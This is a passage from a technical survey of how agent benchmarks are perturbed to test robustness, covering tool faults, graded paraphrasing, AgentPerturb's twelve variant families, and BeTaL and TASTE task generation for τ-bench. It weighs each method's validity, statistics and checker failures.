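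Some faults also take effect only when the agent calls the affected tool. In Kraishan's tests, missing tools took effect in only 71% of rollouts and renamed inputs in 74%. Without a record of which rollouts had the fault, the unaffected ones would have diluted the measured effect.

All six faults in AgentRobustBench produce an error message. Kraishan also tested a fault without one, in which a tool returned a plausible but wrong value. Agents treated the result as a problem in 58.8% of these rollouts, compared with 91.3% after an explicit error and 26.8% when nothing was wrong.

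Quiet faults can produce invalid variants. As *SSCBench* (2026) points out, later tool calls may reveal the true value in one rollout but not in another. If the payment app reports a balance of $80 instead of $120, and no other tool shows the correct amount, even a perfect agent can't correctly answer a question about the balance.

How long a fault lasts matters as much as how often it occurs. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) based the mixture of faults in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* on 57,240 GitHub discussions of tool software. Of the faults they used, 91% lasted until somebody fixed them, and fewer than 1% were brief and went away by themselves. They caution that people are more likely to report lasting faults, so these are not the rates an agent would meet in normal use.

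AgentRobustBench mostly tests faults that a single retry can overcome. In an additional experiment, Zhou and colleagues let the timeout recur up to three times, and one small model's success rate fell from 47.7% to 14.6%. If a fault is permanent and the task can't be completed another way, an agent can at best report the problem, and a checker that accepts only the original result will mark the agent as failing.

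## Paraphrasing task instructions at graded strengths

Paraphrasing the request hardly lowered scores in AgentRobustBench, but Rabanser and colleagues found larger drops in their reliability study with an equally simple method. GPT-4o rewords the instruction, while the environment and the success checker stay the same. The study defines four levels of rewording, each with its own system prompt (the standing instructions that GPT-4o receives) and temperature (which sets how random its word choices are).

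The table shows how one phrase from a flight request, "would like to depart after 11 AM", changes across the four levels. The strong example comes from the paper, and the other three are illustrations.

| Level | Temperature | Changes the prompt asks for | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.7 | Synonyms, formality, active or passive voice | "would prefer to leave after 11 AM" |
| Medium | 0.8 | Reordered information, restructured sentences | "After 11 AM is when I'd like to leave" |
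| Strong | 0.9 | Conversational rewrites, implied information, personas | "Prefer not to leave super early, so after 11 works" |
| Naturalistic | 0.9 | Typos, abbreviations, sentence fragments | "leaving after 11am pls" |

The paper illustrates the naturalistic level with a different task, a question about the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. One rewording is "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower? (most recent census)".

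GPT-4o wrote five rewordings of each task. A program removed stray formatting and discarded any rewording shorter than 10 characters, which catches empty replies but little else. It saved the rest so that every agent received the same texts. On τ-bench, the model playing the customer was also told to keep the same style in later messages.

### What the study measured

The reported results use only the naturalistic level. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web browsing and reading files, and on 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks. They left out the other 24 because an earlier audit had found errors in them. Their prompt-robustness score is the ratio described earlier, accuracy on the reworded tasks divided by accuracy on the original ones, capped at 1.

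Averaged over the two benchmarks, the scores range from 0.76 to 0.96 on the study's dashboard, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. They are lower on GAIA, ranging from 0.66 to 1.00 with an average of 0.82, according to Princeton's *Benchmark* page. Together, these figures imply an average of about 0.90 on τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that paraphrasing has less effect on τ-bench because only a few sequences of tool calls make sense there. On GAIA, a slightly different reading of the question can start a completely different web search.

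The ratio makes weak agents hard to compare with strong ones. On GAIA, an agent that fell from 12.9% to about 8.5% scored 0.66. Another fell from 79.2% to about 70% and scored 0.88, although it lost twice as many points. Judging from the dashboard's averages, the weaker agent is Claude 3 Haiku. It scored a perfect 1.00 on τ-bench, according to Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku* page, but its accuracy there was only 20.5%, so it had few successes to lose. The cap at 1 also adds a small bias because it removes chance gains but keeps chance losses, so even an agent that rewording doesn't affect will score slightly below 1 on average.

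Broken rewordings probably explain only a small part of the GAIA drops. All agents received the same texts, and one that answered 73.3% of the original questions scored 0.96. If many rewordings had been impossible to answer, that agent should have lost more, unless other rewordings made their questions easier.

Leaked answers are harder to rule out as a cause. While auditing the GAIA runs, Princeton researchers found many cases in which an agent went straight to a website that hosts the answers. They have since blocked the common sites. But an agent that finds an answer by searching for the question's exact text, or remembers it from training, loses that advantage once the text changes, so its score would fall even if it understood the rewording.

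### Whether the levels measure strength

A language model gives each possible next word a probability and then draws one. The temperature *T* changes these probabilities by raising each to the power 1/*T* and rescaling the results to add up to 1. Suppose one word has a 90% chance and another 10% at *T* = 1. The second word's chance is then about 4% at *T* = 0.7, which the mild level uses, and 8% at *T* = 0.9, which the strong and naturalistic levels use.

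Less likely words therefore appear more often at the higher levels, and the five rewordings of a task differ more from one another. But a less likely word is not necessarily further from the original meaning. In "depart after 11 AM", replacing "after" with "later than" keeps the meaning, while replacing it with "around" changes which flights are acceptable.

The system prompts probably cause most of the difference between levels. The strong and naturalistic levels have the same temperature and differ only in their prompts. Other pairs of levels differ in both prompt and temperature, so a difference in success couldn't be attributed to either one. The levels also involve different kinds of change, and nobody can say in advance whether a typo is a larger perturbation than a chatty rewrite.

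Rabanser and colleagues report no comparison of the four levels, so their study offers no evidence that success falls from mild to strong. This would be easy to test, since each additional level would take 955 rollouts per agent on these two benchmarks, assuming one rollout for each of a task's five rewordings.

Other experiments suggest that the order may not hold. In AgentRobustBench, typos hurt performance more than full paraphrases did. Kim, Song and colleagues reported an even sharper contrast in *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026). They reworded 226 household instructions in 29 ways each and tested small models in ALFWorld, a simulated home. Some of the models had extra training on the benchmark's fixed instructions.

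Rephrasing "put a book in sidetable" as a polite question hardly affected these specially trained models, but replacing the nouns, as in "put a novel in the end table", hurt their performance far more. The larger models, with 7 billion parameters, completed 76% to 96% of the original tasks but typically fewer than 20% when a synonym replaced the object's name. They could interpret most of the synonyms, matching nearly 80% to the right object when given a full list. During a task, however, an agent that sees a book can't rule out a separate "novel" in a drawer it hasn't opened.

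Frontier models without such narrow training may handle synonyms much better, but the experiment shows that a single noun can matter more than sentence structure.

The effect also depends on what else the instruction contains. In *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*, Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026) had a model degrade the descriptions of programming tasks in three ways, by using vaguer words, deleting one requirement or adding typos. On HumanEval, whose descriptions are short, these changes produced 0.40 new successes for every new failure. On LiveCodeBench, whose tasks also list constraints and worked examples, the ratio was 0.99, so the changes had almost no net effect. The worked examples often supply information that the damaged sentence no longer gives. Deleting a requirement sometimes helped, because the requirement had led the model solving the task toward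 the wrong algorithm.

### How a rewording breaks an untouched checker

Suppose the instruction is "Schedule a $50 payment to Alice for May 20 from my checking account, with the memo Rent-05". The success checker requires a scheduled payment with exactly that amount, recipient, date, account and memo. A language model produces three rewordings, each with one flaw.

| Flaw | Reworded instruction | What a sensible agent does |
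|---|---|---|
| Missing date | "Send Alice $50 from checking, memo Rent-05" | Pays today |
| Softened constraint | "Schedule $50 to Alice for May 20, ideally from checking, memo Rent-05" | Uses savings because checking is nearly empty |
| Changed string | "Schedule $50 to Alice for May 20 from checking and label it May rent" | Enters the memo "May rent" |

The checker rejects all three payments, although the agent followed the instruction each time. The two quick tests for invalid variants miss these false fails because neither test uses the instruction.

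The published examples from the reliability study contain similar drift, even though the prompt requires all information to be kept. The original flight request includes three checked bags. One strong rewording mentions "a few bags with me", three in total, but doesn't say that the traveler wants to check them. An agent could reasonably book no checked bags and could then fail the task, because τ-bench compares the final database with a stored target. Two rewordings from the same level also change the departure time preference in opposite directions. One turns the wish to leave after 11 AM into a strict rule, "nothing before 11 AM please", while the one in the table makes it sound more flexible.

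Drift can also make a task easier. One naturalistic rewording of the Eiffel Tower question asks for the population of Paris, so the agent no longer has to work out the country and its capital. The stored answer is still correct, but success on this variant isn't evidence that the agent could have answered the original.

In the most serious cases, the instruction no longer has a correct answer. One of the programming tasks that Akli and colleagues altered is to find the smallest possible sum of a list of distinct positive integers in which no two add up to *k*. Their version omits the words "distinct positive". Taken literally, it allows negative numbers, so there is no smallest sum. The original tests still check for one, and the worked examples are the only hint of what the question means.

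### Automatic filters and human review

The fastest useful filter compares the numbers in the paraphrase with those in the original, which takes almost no computing time. In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026), a program rejected any paraphrase of a math problem if its numbers differed from the original's, and had the model try again. This filter would catch the missing date above and the changed memo, which happens to contain a number, but it would miss "ideally from checking". It would also reject a harmless change from "3 bags" to "three bags" unless the program treats the two as equal.

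A second language model can judge whether a paraphrase keeps the meaning, but it may be too lenient. In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a model reworded instructions for robots, and each rewording had to pass both a model judge and a numerical threshold for sentence similarity to the original. One of the researchers then reviewed 240 rewordings that had passed and concluded that 78 (32%) changed the task. This is one person's opinion, and that person knew the study's hypotheses, but it is a reason to be cautious about the near-perfect ratings GPT-5.4 gave AgentRobustBench's paraphrases. In the robot study, the measured effects of rewording stayed within their original confidence intervals when the researchers counted only the pairs this reviewer had accepted.

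Akli and colleagues obtained better agreement. Three researchers checked 100 of the altered programming tasks and agreed with 97% of the model judge's verdicts on whether the edit followed the rules. It may be easier to judge whether an edit removed exactly one requirement than whether two sentences mean the same thing.

In *MacAgentBench*, which tests agents on a Mac desktop, Fu, Fu and colleagues (2026) expanded 169 base tasks into four variants each, for a total of 676. They first changed values such as file names, dates and text, and updated the set-up and evaluation scripts to match. For example, a task to create a note called "Meeting Notes" might become one to create "Project Summary" with different contents. A language model then reworded the instruction, and people reviewed every rewording.

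This order keeps the two kinds of change separate during generation. The scripts already contain the new values, so reviewers can treat any value that the language model alters as an error. This matters because the benchmark contains many exact strings. One task requires the agent to add the line "Reviewed on Tuesday." to a note, and another requires a file to contain "otp_code: none" if there is no matching email. If the model changed "none" to "nothing", the instruction would still read naturally, but the checker could reject an agent that followed it correctly.

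The finished variants differ from their base tasks in both values and wording, so if an agent does worse on one, the score alone can't show which change was responsible. Fu and colleagues also don't grade the rewordings by strength. Their method is better suited to making a larger benchmark than to measuring sensitivity to wording.

The researchers did more than review instructions. Two teams completed and checked each other's tasks, and the researchers then ran one strong agent on the whole benchmark and read its logs for every task. They report no false passes or false fails, but one run can't reveal every fault in a checker. One published script tests whether a reminder is due next week by adding 1 to the current week's number. In the last week of the year, the next week is number 1, so the script as printed would reject a correct reminder, a fault that a reviewer who only compares two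 wordings would miss.

Human work depends on the number of rewordings. At one minute per review, the 676 instructions in MacAgentBench would take about 11 hours and the 955 in the reliability study about 16. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) covers 53,966 benchmark questions and describes paraphrasing them all by hand as infeasible. Even reviewing one rewording of each would take about 900 hours at the same rate.

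Reviewing every rewording is practical for a benchmark the size of the reliability study's, because a person has to do it only once and every agent can then use the same stored texts. For a much larger benchmark, a program can check the numbers and required strings in every rewording, and people can review a random sample. They should also read the rewordings on which several agents fail after passing the original, or pass after failing it. The random sample is still necessary because a flawed rewording may not change any agent's result.

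## AgentPerturb: a language model selects, writes and checks each change

MacAgentBench relied on people to confirm that each rewording kept the original meaning. In AgentPerturb, which Xu and colleagues published in October 2026, language models decide what to change in a task, write the change and check it. The changes go beyond rewording, and some delete facts the agent needs or add false ones, which makes it harder to know whether the original success checker still applies.

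The base tasks come from two benchmarks of long office work. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) contains tasks written by bankers, consultants and lawyers. Each task is set in a simulated project with about 166 files, and a judge model grades the result against a list of criteria. *The Tool Decathlon* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduces the second benchmark, Toolathlon. Its tasks span 32 applications, such as email and online shops, and a script checks the final state.

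### Twelve families of variants

Xu and colleagues divide what an agent reads into four targets: the user's request, the procedures to follow, the context from earlier conversation, and the tool descriptions. Information in each target can be missing, redundant or incorrect, which gives 4 × 3 = 12 families. Each variant changes only one target. The paper illustrates the families with an imagined coding task:

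| Target | Missing | Redundant | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's request | Omits how long to keep cached data | Adds an earlier request about deployment | Names the branch `release` instead of `main` |
| Procedures | Omits a required approval | Keeps an obsolete workflow beside the current one | "Merge before test" instead of "test before merge" |
| Earlier context | Omits an error report needed for diagnosis | Includes talk about another project | Links a setting to the wrong module |
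| Tool descriptions | Hides a required input | Lists duplicate names for one operation | Lists `search-code` when the real name is `search_code` |

The branch example would cause a false fail if the checker still expected the change on `main`. The prompt AgentPerturb uses to write variants is stricter than this example. It allows typos in numbers, dates and names but requires their values to stay the same.

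### From base task to variant

DeepSeek-V4-Pro first reads the base task and picks one target and one type that suit it. In the experiment, every task received a variant from all 12 families, which left nothing to pick, so it's unclear what this step contributed.

A model then rewrites the chosen target. Its prompt contains the original text and a list of permitted changes. To make a request incomplete, the model can drop an essential fact or the required answer format. To make a request redundant, it adds at least 300 words of backstory. It can also add three to six tools that don't exist or that nearly duplicate real ones. The prompt also assigns the model a role, such as a hurried user, and bans words like "fake" and "benchmark" that could reveal the change. A program writes the new text into a copy of the task and doesn't change the checker's files.

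The prompt requires at least one trick but sets no maximum, so changes vary in strength. In one published variant, the earlier conversation names a folder that doesn't exist, an unavailable search tool and the wrong tool for reading documents. A separate change in the same conversation caused the wrong final answer.

APEX-Agents tasks have no earlier conversations, so the model has to invent one before it can add a flaw to it. Each task has one base version, and Xu and colleagues don't say whether it includes the unflawed conversation. If it has only the plain request, the variant adds both a conversation and a flaw, and comparing the two versions can't separate their effects. Also running the task with the unflawed conversation would separate them.

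### A missing number and an unchanged answer

One APEX-Agents task is to calculate how much value an acquisition adds to the buyer. Investors value the buyer at 17.1 times its yearly earnings. The buyer pays 4.5 times yearly earnings for a company that earns $466 million. If investors value the acquired company's earnings at 17.1 times as well, the deal adds (17.1 − 4.5) × 466 = $5,871.6 million.

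The variant deletes the 17.1 from a plan in the earlier conversation. In the published rollout, the agent calculated 4.5 × 466 = $2,097.0 million, which is the purchase price.

Deleting information can make a task impossible for the agent to finish alone, so Xu and colleagues attach a note to these variants that requires the agent to ask for the missing information. A simulated user then supplies it. The correct answer remains $5,871.6 million.

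According to the paper's main text, the agent has to request the multiple before it can reach the answer. But according to an appendix, the 17.1 figure also appears twice in a slide deck that the agent can open. An agent could read the deck and calculate the right answer without asking. If the adapted protocol requires a question, it would wrongly fail that agent. Xu and colleagues also write that the benchmark's original grader scores both versions. That grader checks only the result, so it would accept the answer. It is unclear from the description which rule applied.

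Whether a variant with missing information is still the same task depends on what the experimenter wants to measure. The goal and the answer are the same, but the base task mainly tests a calculation, while the variant also tests whether the agent notices the gap and finds a way to fill it. A lower score on the variant is useful evidence about how agents handle incomplete requests, but poor evidence that their success on the complete request was fragile. Such variants are better treated as new tasks with the same answer, and their scores reported separately.

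The score also depends on how available the prompt makes the user seem. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) deleted information from task instructions and gave agents a tool for questioning a simulated user. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions in 300 rollouts when its prompt described a user waiting to answer, and 124 when the prompt described a busy executive. Access to the user raised the model's partial-credit score by 25.6 points with the first prompt and 16.7 with the second.

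Pu and colleagues also ran the same variants without the tool, which separates the effect of losing information from the agent's ability to recover it. On 100 variants of tool-use tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded at least once in three attempts on 47% without the tool and 78% with it. It scored 100% on the base tasks because the team had kept only tasks it had already solved, so rerunning the unchanged tasks would probably have produced some of the drop.

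### A model as the judge of validity

Before AgentPerturb accepts a variant, a verifier model that did not help write it checks that only the chosen target changed, that the goal and the correct answer are the same, that at least one route to success remains, and that the variant still runs. The benchmark's own validators also check what they can, such as whether the tool definitions have a valid format. If any check fails, the system discards the candidate and generates another.

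A program could answer the question about the changed target exactly by comparing files. Solvability is harder to judge, because the verifier only reads the variant and doesn't attempt it. The slide deck in the acquisition task shows how easy it is to overlook what an agent could still find out.

Xu and colleagues don't name the verifier model, compare its verdicts with a person's or report how many candidates it rejected. For another benchmark, *D3-Gym* (2026), a judge model agreed with a human on 48 of 52 task outputs and wrongly rejected the other four. Vidgen and colleagues compared their grader with experts on 747 criteria and found 98.5% agreement. Both tests concern grading an agent's work, so they don't show how well a model can judge whether a variant is solvable.

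The rejection rate indicates how many invalid candidates the verifier has to catch. Suppose 20% of candidates are invalid, and the verifier rejects 90% of those and accepts 95% of the valid ones. Out of every 100 candidates, it accepts 2 invalid and 76 valid ones, so 2.6% of the accepted variants are invalid.

The share of invalid variants is much higher when a family doesn't suit a task. If 95% of the candidates for that combination are invalid, the same verifier accepts two invalid candidates for every valid one. Because the system generates candidates until one passes, the variant it keeps is invalid two times out of three. AgentPerturb runs this risk because it needs a variant from every family for every task. Rejection counts for each family would show which families are most likely to have this problem.

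Pu and colleagues ran agents on their variants instead of relying only on a model's reading of them. They made 233 candidates from 13 tasks set in a simulated software company and classified 18 as new tasks. In those cases, every attempt failed in the same way, and a judge model decided the agents had done what the altered instruction asked. For example, "Find me all users between the age of 18-34" might become "Find me all users", a clear request with a different answer.

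This method takes more computation, since three attempts at each of 233 candidates would require 699 rollouts. Its results also depend on the agents used, because repeated failure doesn't prove that a variant is impossible. On the tool-use benchmark, Opus 4.5 later solved 14% of the variants that Pu and colleagues had classified as always failing without the missing information.

Xu and colleagues don't report how much it cost to generate the variants. Writing and verifying a variant takes at least two model calls, so the 600 variants needed at least 1,200 calls, plus any for rejected candidates. These calls probably cost little compared with the experiment's 6,500 agent rollouts, each of which can involve many calls.

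### What ten models lost

Xu and colleagues tested ten models on 25 tasks from each benchmark, with 12 variants per task. Every model used the same scaffold, Codex CLI, and attempted each base task and each variant once.

| Benchmark | Average on base tasks | Average on variants | Drop | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APEX-Agents | 70.3% | 55.0% | 15.3 points | 21.8% |
| Toolathlon | 25.0% | 18.4% | 6.6 points | 26.4% |

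Toolathlon scores fall by a larger fraction but fewer points, because models solved only a quarter of its base tasks on average.

Every model scored lower on the variants of both benchmarks, which would be very unlikely if the changes had no effect. The figures for individual models are much less certain. Bjarnason and colleagues found that the same agent's scores on a 500-task benchmark had a standard deviation of more than 1.5 points between runs. With the same randomness per task, the standard deviation on 25 tasks would be at least 1.5 × √20 = 6.7 points.

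GLM-5.2 solved four of the 25 Toolathlon base tasks (16%) and 7.1% of the variants, a relative loss of 56%. Had it solved three base tasks instead of four, the loss would have been 41%. On APEX-Agents, Vidgen and colleagues ran each task eight times. GPT-5.2 solved 40.0% of the tasks at least once but only 11.0% every time, so it succeeded in some runs and failed in others on 29% of them.

The single base rollout is the weakest part of the design, because all 12 variants of a task share it. If the agent fails the base task by bad luck, all 12 comparisons are wrong in the same direction. Running each base task 12 times would remove most of this noise and less than double the total number of rollouts. It would also match the number of runs on base tasks and variants, as the VDL study did.

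Xu and colleagues write that their APEX-Agents scores include partial credit, but eight of the ten base scores are exact multiples of 4%, which is what pass-or-fail grading of 25 tasks would produce. Only the base scores of GPT-5.6-Sol (85.5%) and Claude Opus 5 (81.0%) require partial credit. If the grading differed between models, comparisons between them would be unreliable.

The choice of tasks also limits the results. Xu and colleagues kept 25 Toolathlon tasks for which the base task and all 12 variants finished within their computing budget. A change that sends an agent into a long loop makes a task less likely to finish, so this selection may hide some of the worst effects. Xu and colleagues count 79 tasks in Toolathlon, while its creators count 108.

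AgentPerturb also describes its 25 APEX-Agents tasks as the whole benchmark. The original release has 480 tasks, and Mercor's *APEX-Agents 1.1*, released in September 2026, has 240. It is therefore unclear how the 25 were chosen, and the scores may not represent the full benchmark.

For five models, Xu and colleagues report that changes to procedures and redundant information hurt performance most on APEX-Agents, though several families had similar effects. On Toolathlon, removing information from the user's request did far more damage than any other family. This may be because Toolathlon's requests are deliberately vague and agents have to infer details from the data in the apps, so deleting another detail may remove the last clue. Deletion may also make some variants unsolvable, and the scores don't show which variants are unsolvable and which are only harder.

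The 12 families often break the same tasks, so their effects are less diverse than they look. Xu and colleagues correlated the losses from each pair of families across tasks and models. The average correlation was 0.45 for families with the same target, 0.37 for those with the same type and 0.39 for those with neither in common. They conclude that where a change is made matters more than its type, but the difference in correlation is small.

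Success rates also don't measure the extra tokens a model may use to solve a variant. Tencent's Hunyuan-3-High used 73% more tokens on average in successful rollouts on the variants than in successful rollouts on the base tasks. The median hardly changed, so a few very long rollouts caused most of the increase.

### When a smaller edit does more harm

Xu and colleagues tested whether larger edits cause larger losses, using 67 variants that altered Hunyuan-3-High's tools. They ranked four kinds of edit by size, from one field to the whole set of tools. The last column converts their percentages back into numbers of rollouts.

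| Edit, from smallest to largest | Variants | Drop | Net successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a tool's description | 19 | 21.1 points | 4 |
| Change a tool's list of allowed actions | 6 | 16.7 | 1 |
| Add a tool that doesn't exist | 23 | 4.3 | 1 |
| Remove a tool | 19 | 5.3 | 1 |

The AgentPerturb paper's explanation is that a false description causes no error. In one variant, `read_text_file` is falsely described as able to read only certain types of file. The tool still works, but an agent that believes the description may never try it. If the tool is missing from the list, the agent can see that and may look for another way to open the file, such as writing a short program. A fake `zip_folder` tool does no harm if the agent has no reason to compress a folder.

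Results from *PlanBench-XL* (2026) fit this explanation. When the benchmark blocked a useful tool and offered faulty alternatives, at most 3% of the alternatives that models called were tools whose functions merely sounded similar. Tools that silently returned plausible wrong values did more damage than those that reported an error.

Xu and colleagues also read the logs of 30 variants that DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed after solving the base task. In 27, the agent never remarked that anything might be wrong. They didn't read the logs of successful runs, so we don't know how often noticing a problem led to a recovery.

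But the table is weak evidence about the four edits. Replacing a description and removing a tool differ by a net three rollouts. If five failures fell at random across two groups of 19, a split of 4 to 1 or more uneven would occur about a third of the time. The groups also contain different tasks. The ranking doesn't measure the size of the edits, since a new description can change more text than removing a short tool.

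Other experiments found larger effects from the edits that seem harmless in *AgentPerturb*. In Kraishan's fault tests, removing a tool was the only fault that clearly reduced recovery, and in *AgentRobustBench*, extra tools written by a language model lowered models' scores by an average of 9 points. The effect of removing a tool presumably depends on whether another tool can do the same job.

Pu and colleagues provide better evidence that a smaller edit can do more harm. They tested the same 233 combinations of task and missing information in two ways, by deleting the information and by replacing it with a vague phrase. Gemini 3 Flash succeeded at least once in three attempts on 29.6% of the variants with deletions and 19.2% of those with vague phrases. One vague variant asked for a table header in "a specific shade of blue" instead of sky blue (#87CEEB). They suggest that vague wording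 leads agents to guess confidently, while missing information is easier to notice. All these variants come from only 13 base tasks, so the difference may not hold elsewhere.

The size of an edit is a better guide to its effect when the kind of edit stays the same. In LHAW's tool-use tasks, all five models scored 4 to 22 points lower with two pieces of information missing than with one, although the two groups contained different tasks. In *EA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on imperfect instructions, some scores also fell as more information was missing or contradictory. An experimenter could build a scale of perturbation strength by deleting one, two and then three facts from the same request. AgentPerturb has only one variant per family for each task, so it can't show how the effect grows with the size of the change.

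## BeTaL and TASTE: two ways of generating harder τ-bench tasks

BeTaL and TASTE both build on the customer-service benchmark τ-bench. They are designed to generate difficult tasks, whereas AgentPerturb changes a task and then measures how far the success rate falls.

In *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), the agent works for an airline or an online shop. A second language model plays the customer and follows an instruction that the agent can't see. The agent has a written policy and tools that read or change the company's database. When the conversation ends, the success checker compares the database with the state that the reference tool calls produce. It can also check the agent's messages for required facts, such as a refund amount.

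This check is fair only if each task has one acceptable outcome. If the instruction doesn't say how the customer wants to pay, the customer may choose a different card in each rollout, and only one choice will match the expected outcome. Yao and colleagues therefore ran an agent more than 40 times on each retail task, looked at the tasks with low success, and reworded unclear instructions. Some faults remained, and in March 2026 Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, released *τ³-Bench*, which corrects wrong expected actions and ambiguities in the older tasks.

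### BeTaL searches for a chosen success rate

*Automating Benchmark Design* (Dsouza, Vishwakarma and colleagues, 2025) presents BeTaL, short for Benchmark Tuning with an LLM-in-the-loop. BeTaL requires a task generator with adjustable parameters. For the airline tasks, these are the number of actions (1 to 6), passengers (1 to 3) and bags (0 to 3), the customer's booking goal (cheapest flight or earliest arrival), and settings for direct flights, return trips, cabin class and insurance. That gives 5,184 combinations if at least one cabin class and one booking goal must be allowed.

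The experimenter names a target, for example that the agent should complete 25% of the tasks. Each round then has four steps:

1. A designer model reads the list of parameters, the target and the results of earlier rounds, and proposes a value for each parameter.
2. A program generates 30 airline tasks with those values, along with their reference calls.
3. The agent attempts the tasks.
4. A program calculates the gap between the measured success rate and the target, and adds it to the designer's next prompt.

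After ten rounds, BeTaL keeps the values with the smallest gap and uses them to generate the final benchmark. This lets an experimenter set difficulty based on its measured effect, whereas the graded paraphrases described earlier depend on how a model interprets a prompt.

Dsouza and colleagues tested the loop on arithmetic puzzles, spatial puzzles with pieces on a grid, and the airline tasks. The agent was always based on OpenAI's o4-mini, and the targets were 25%, 50%, 75% and 90%. They compared BeTaL with three simpler methods. One tries random values and sometimes modifies earlier ones that came close. The other two have the designer propose ten sets of values without feedback and then pick one, using a statistical prediction in one method and a few rollouts in the other.

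The table shows the average gap on 50 new airline tasks, in percentage points.

| Method | GPT-5 as designer | Claude Opus 4.1 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten proposals, choice by prediction | 16.7 | 9.7 | 20.2 |
| Ten proposals, choice by rollouts | 20.8 | 10.0 | 18.5 |
| BeTaL | 13.2 | 7.7 | 10.3 |

Random search, which has no designer, missed by 21.3 points. The paper's headline range of 5.3% to 13.2% matches GPT-5's results on the spatial puzzles and the airline tasks. Its claim of a two- to fourfold improvement is too high for the airline tasks, where the best alternative's gap was only 1.3 to 1.8 times BeTaL's. The experiment had only three repetitions, so the 95% interval around GPT-5's 13.2% is ±10.3 points.

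Part of each gap is unavoidable, because 50 random tasks would rarely produce exactly the target score even if the designer found values that gave the right difficulty. Chance alone would cause an average gap of about 4.7 points across the four targets, so Opus's gap of 7.7 points is quite close to the best this test could show.

Each round of the search used 30 tasks, for which the gap expected from chance is about 6 points. BeTaL's best gaps during the search were smaller than this, averaging 3.9 to 5.3 points. Keeping the best of ten noisy results favours results that were good by luck, which helps to explain why the gaps were larger on new tasks. An experimenter could retest the best two or three settings on new tasks before choosing one.

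The loop also can't reach a difficulty that the generator can't produce. On the airline tasks, the gap was largest at the 90% target for every designer, presumably because o4-mini couldn't complete even the simplest bookings that often.

### Difficulty depends on the agent

BeTaL's 25% target means that o4-mini completes a quarter of the tasks on its first attempt. A stronger agent may find the same tasks easy. Dsouza and colleagues also ran the benchmarks on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both models scored similarly to o4-mini on the airline tasks. Their scores on the two kinds of puzzle were further from the targets, but the benchmarks designed to be harder were generally still harder for them.

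They conclude that the benchmarks transfer to other models. The evidence supports this for the order of difficulty, but less so for the actual percentages. All three models also date from the first half of 2025, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen with a much stronger agent.

An experimenter could rerun the search for each new agent, which would take 300 rollouts per target plus the final test. But if each agent's benchmark were tuned to 50%, all the agents would score about 50%, and the scores could no longer be used to tell which was better. Comparing agents requires a fixed set of tasks. Wu and colleagues reduced the dependence on a single agent by sorting MobileGym's tasks into four difficulty levels based on the average results of eight models. They still describe the levels as diagnostic groups, not properties of the tasks.

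Targeting a low success rate can also favour settings that produce unsolvable tasks. Suppose a fifth of the tasks require a direct flight on a route that has none, and the agent completes 31% of the rest. Its overall success rate is 0.8 × 31% ≈ 25%, which matches the target, so the loop would keep these settings. Dsouza and colleagues assume that the generator's reference answers are correct, and they describe no separate test of solvability. Running the reference calls would catch an impossible booking, but it would miss a task where two flights tie for cheapest and the checker accepts only one.

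### TASTE starts from the tool calls

*A Matter of TASTE* (Keren, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) presents a method meant to make tasks more varied as well as harder. People usually write a benchmark task by inventing a situation and then working out which tools it requires, so many tasks end up with similar procedures. Only 30 of the 50 airline tasks in the version the paper extends have a distinct sequence of reference calls.

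TASTE reverses the order by choosing a sequence of tools first and then having a language model invent a customer who needs it. It starts from *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), which added a phone company where the customer also has tools, for example to change settings on the phone. Unlike some generators, TASTE leaves the tools unchanged.

To find sensible sequences, TASTE trains a simple statistical model that chooses each tool based on the previous two. A language model judges whether each sampled sequence could occur in a real conversation, and a program keeps separate counts for plausible and implausible sequences. From these it calculates *S*⁺(*t*), the share of plausible cases in which tool *t* came next, and *S*⁻(*t*), the same share for implausible cases. It adds 0.1 to every count so that neither share is ever zero. The chance of choosing *t* is then proportional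 to

(*S*⁺(*t*) / *S*⁻(*t*))^*T*

where a higher *T* makes the model favour the plausible tools more strongly. Suppose the last two calls looked up a reservation and cancelled it. Sending a compensation certificate came next in ten plausible sequences and one implausible one, while changing the cancelled flight came next in one plausible sequence and ten implausible ones. With *T* = 1, the model is (10.1 / 1.1)² ≈ 84 times as likely to choose the certificate.

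After the sampler was trained, the language model judge accepted 87% of its airline sequences, compared with 7% when a program chose tools at random. The same kind of judge supplied the training labels, so the 87% partly measures how well the sampler learned to produce what that judge accepts.

TASTE next draws 2,000 sequences and sorts them into groups, one for each task the benchmark needs. It measures the distance between two sequences by adding up the insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one into the other. Replacing a search for direct flights with a search for connecting flights adds 0.33 to the distance, while replacing a tool that reads data with one that changes it adds 1. The most central sequence in each group becomes a task.

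A language model then writes a plain version of the task, in which a cooperative customer makes clear, step-by-step requests, and generates the database records the task needs. A stronger model turns this base task into a harder variant with the same reference calls. It plans ways to mislead the agent, adds confusing records to the database and rewrites the customer's instruction.

In an example from TASTE's prompts, the reference calls send a payment request for an overdue bill of $95.40. The database also contains a bill for $92.00 that isn't overdue, and the customer says the overdue bill is "about $92". An agent that looks at both bills can find the right one.

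### Checks, hints and fallbacks

Every base task must pass three kinds of check. A program confirms that the calls have all their inputs, that the records exist in the right format, and that the reference calls run. A language model then looks for conflicts with the company's policy. Finally, an agent based on Gemini 3 Flash has to complete the task in conversation with the simulated customer.

This solving agent gets the reference calls as hints, in shuffled order and with about 30% of their inputs hidden. A complete list would let it copy the solution, and without hints it might fail a valid task just because it was hard.

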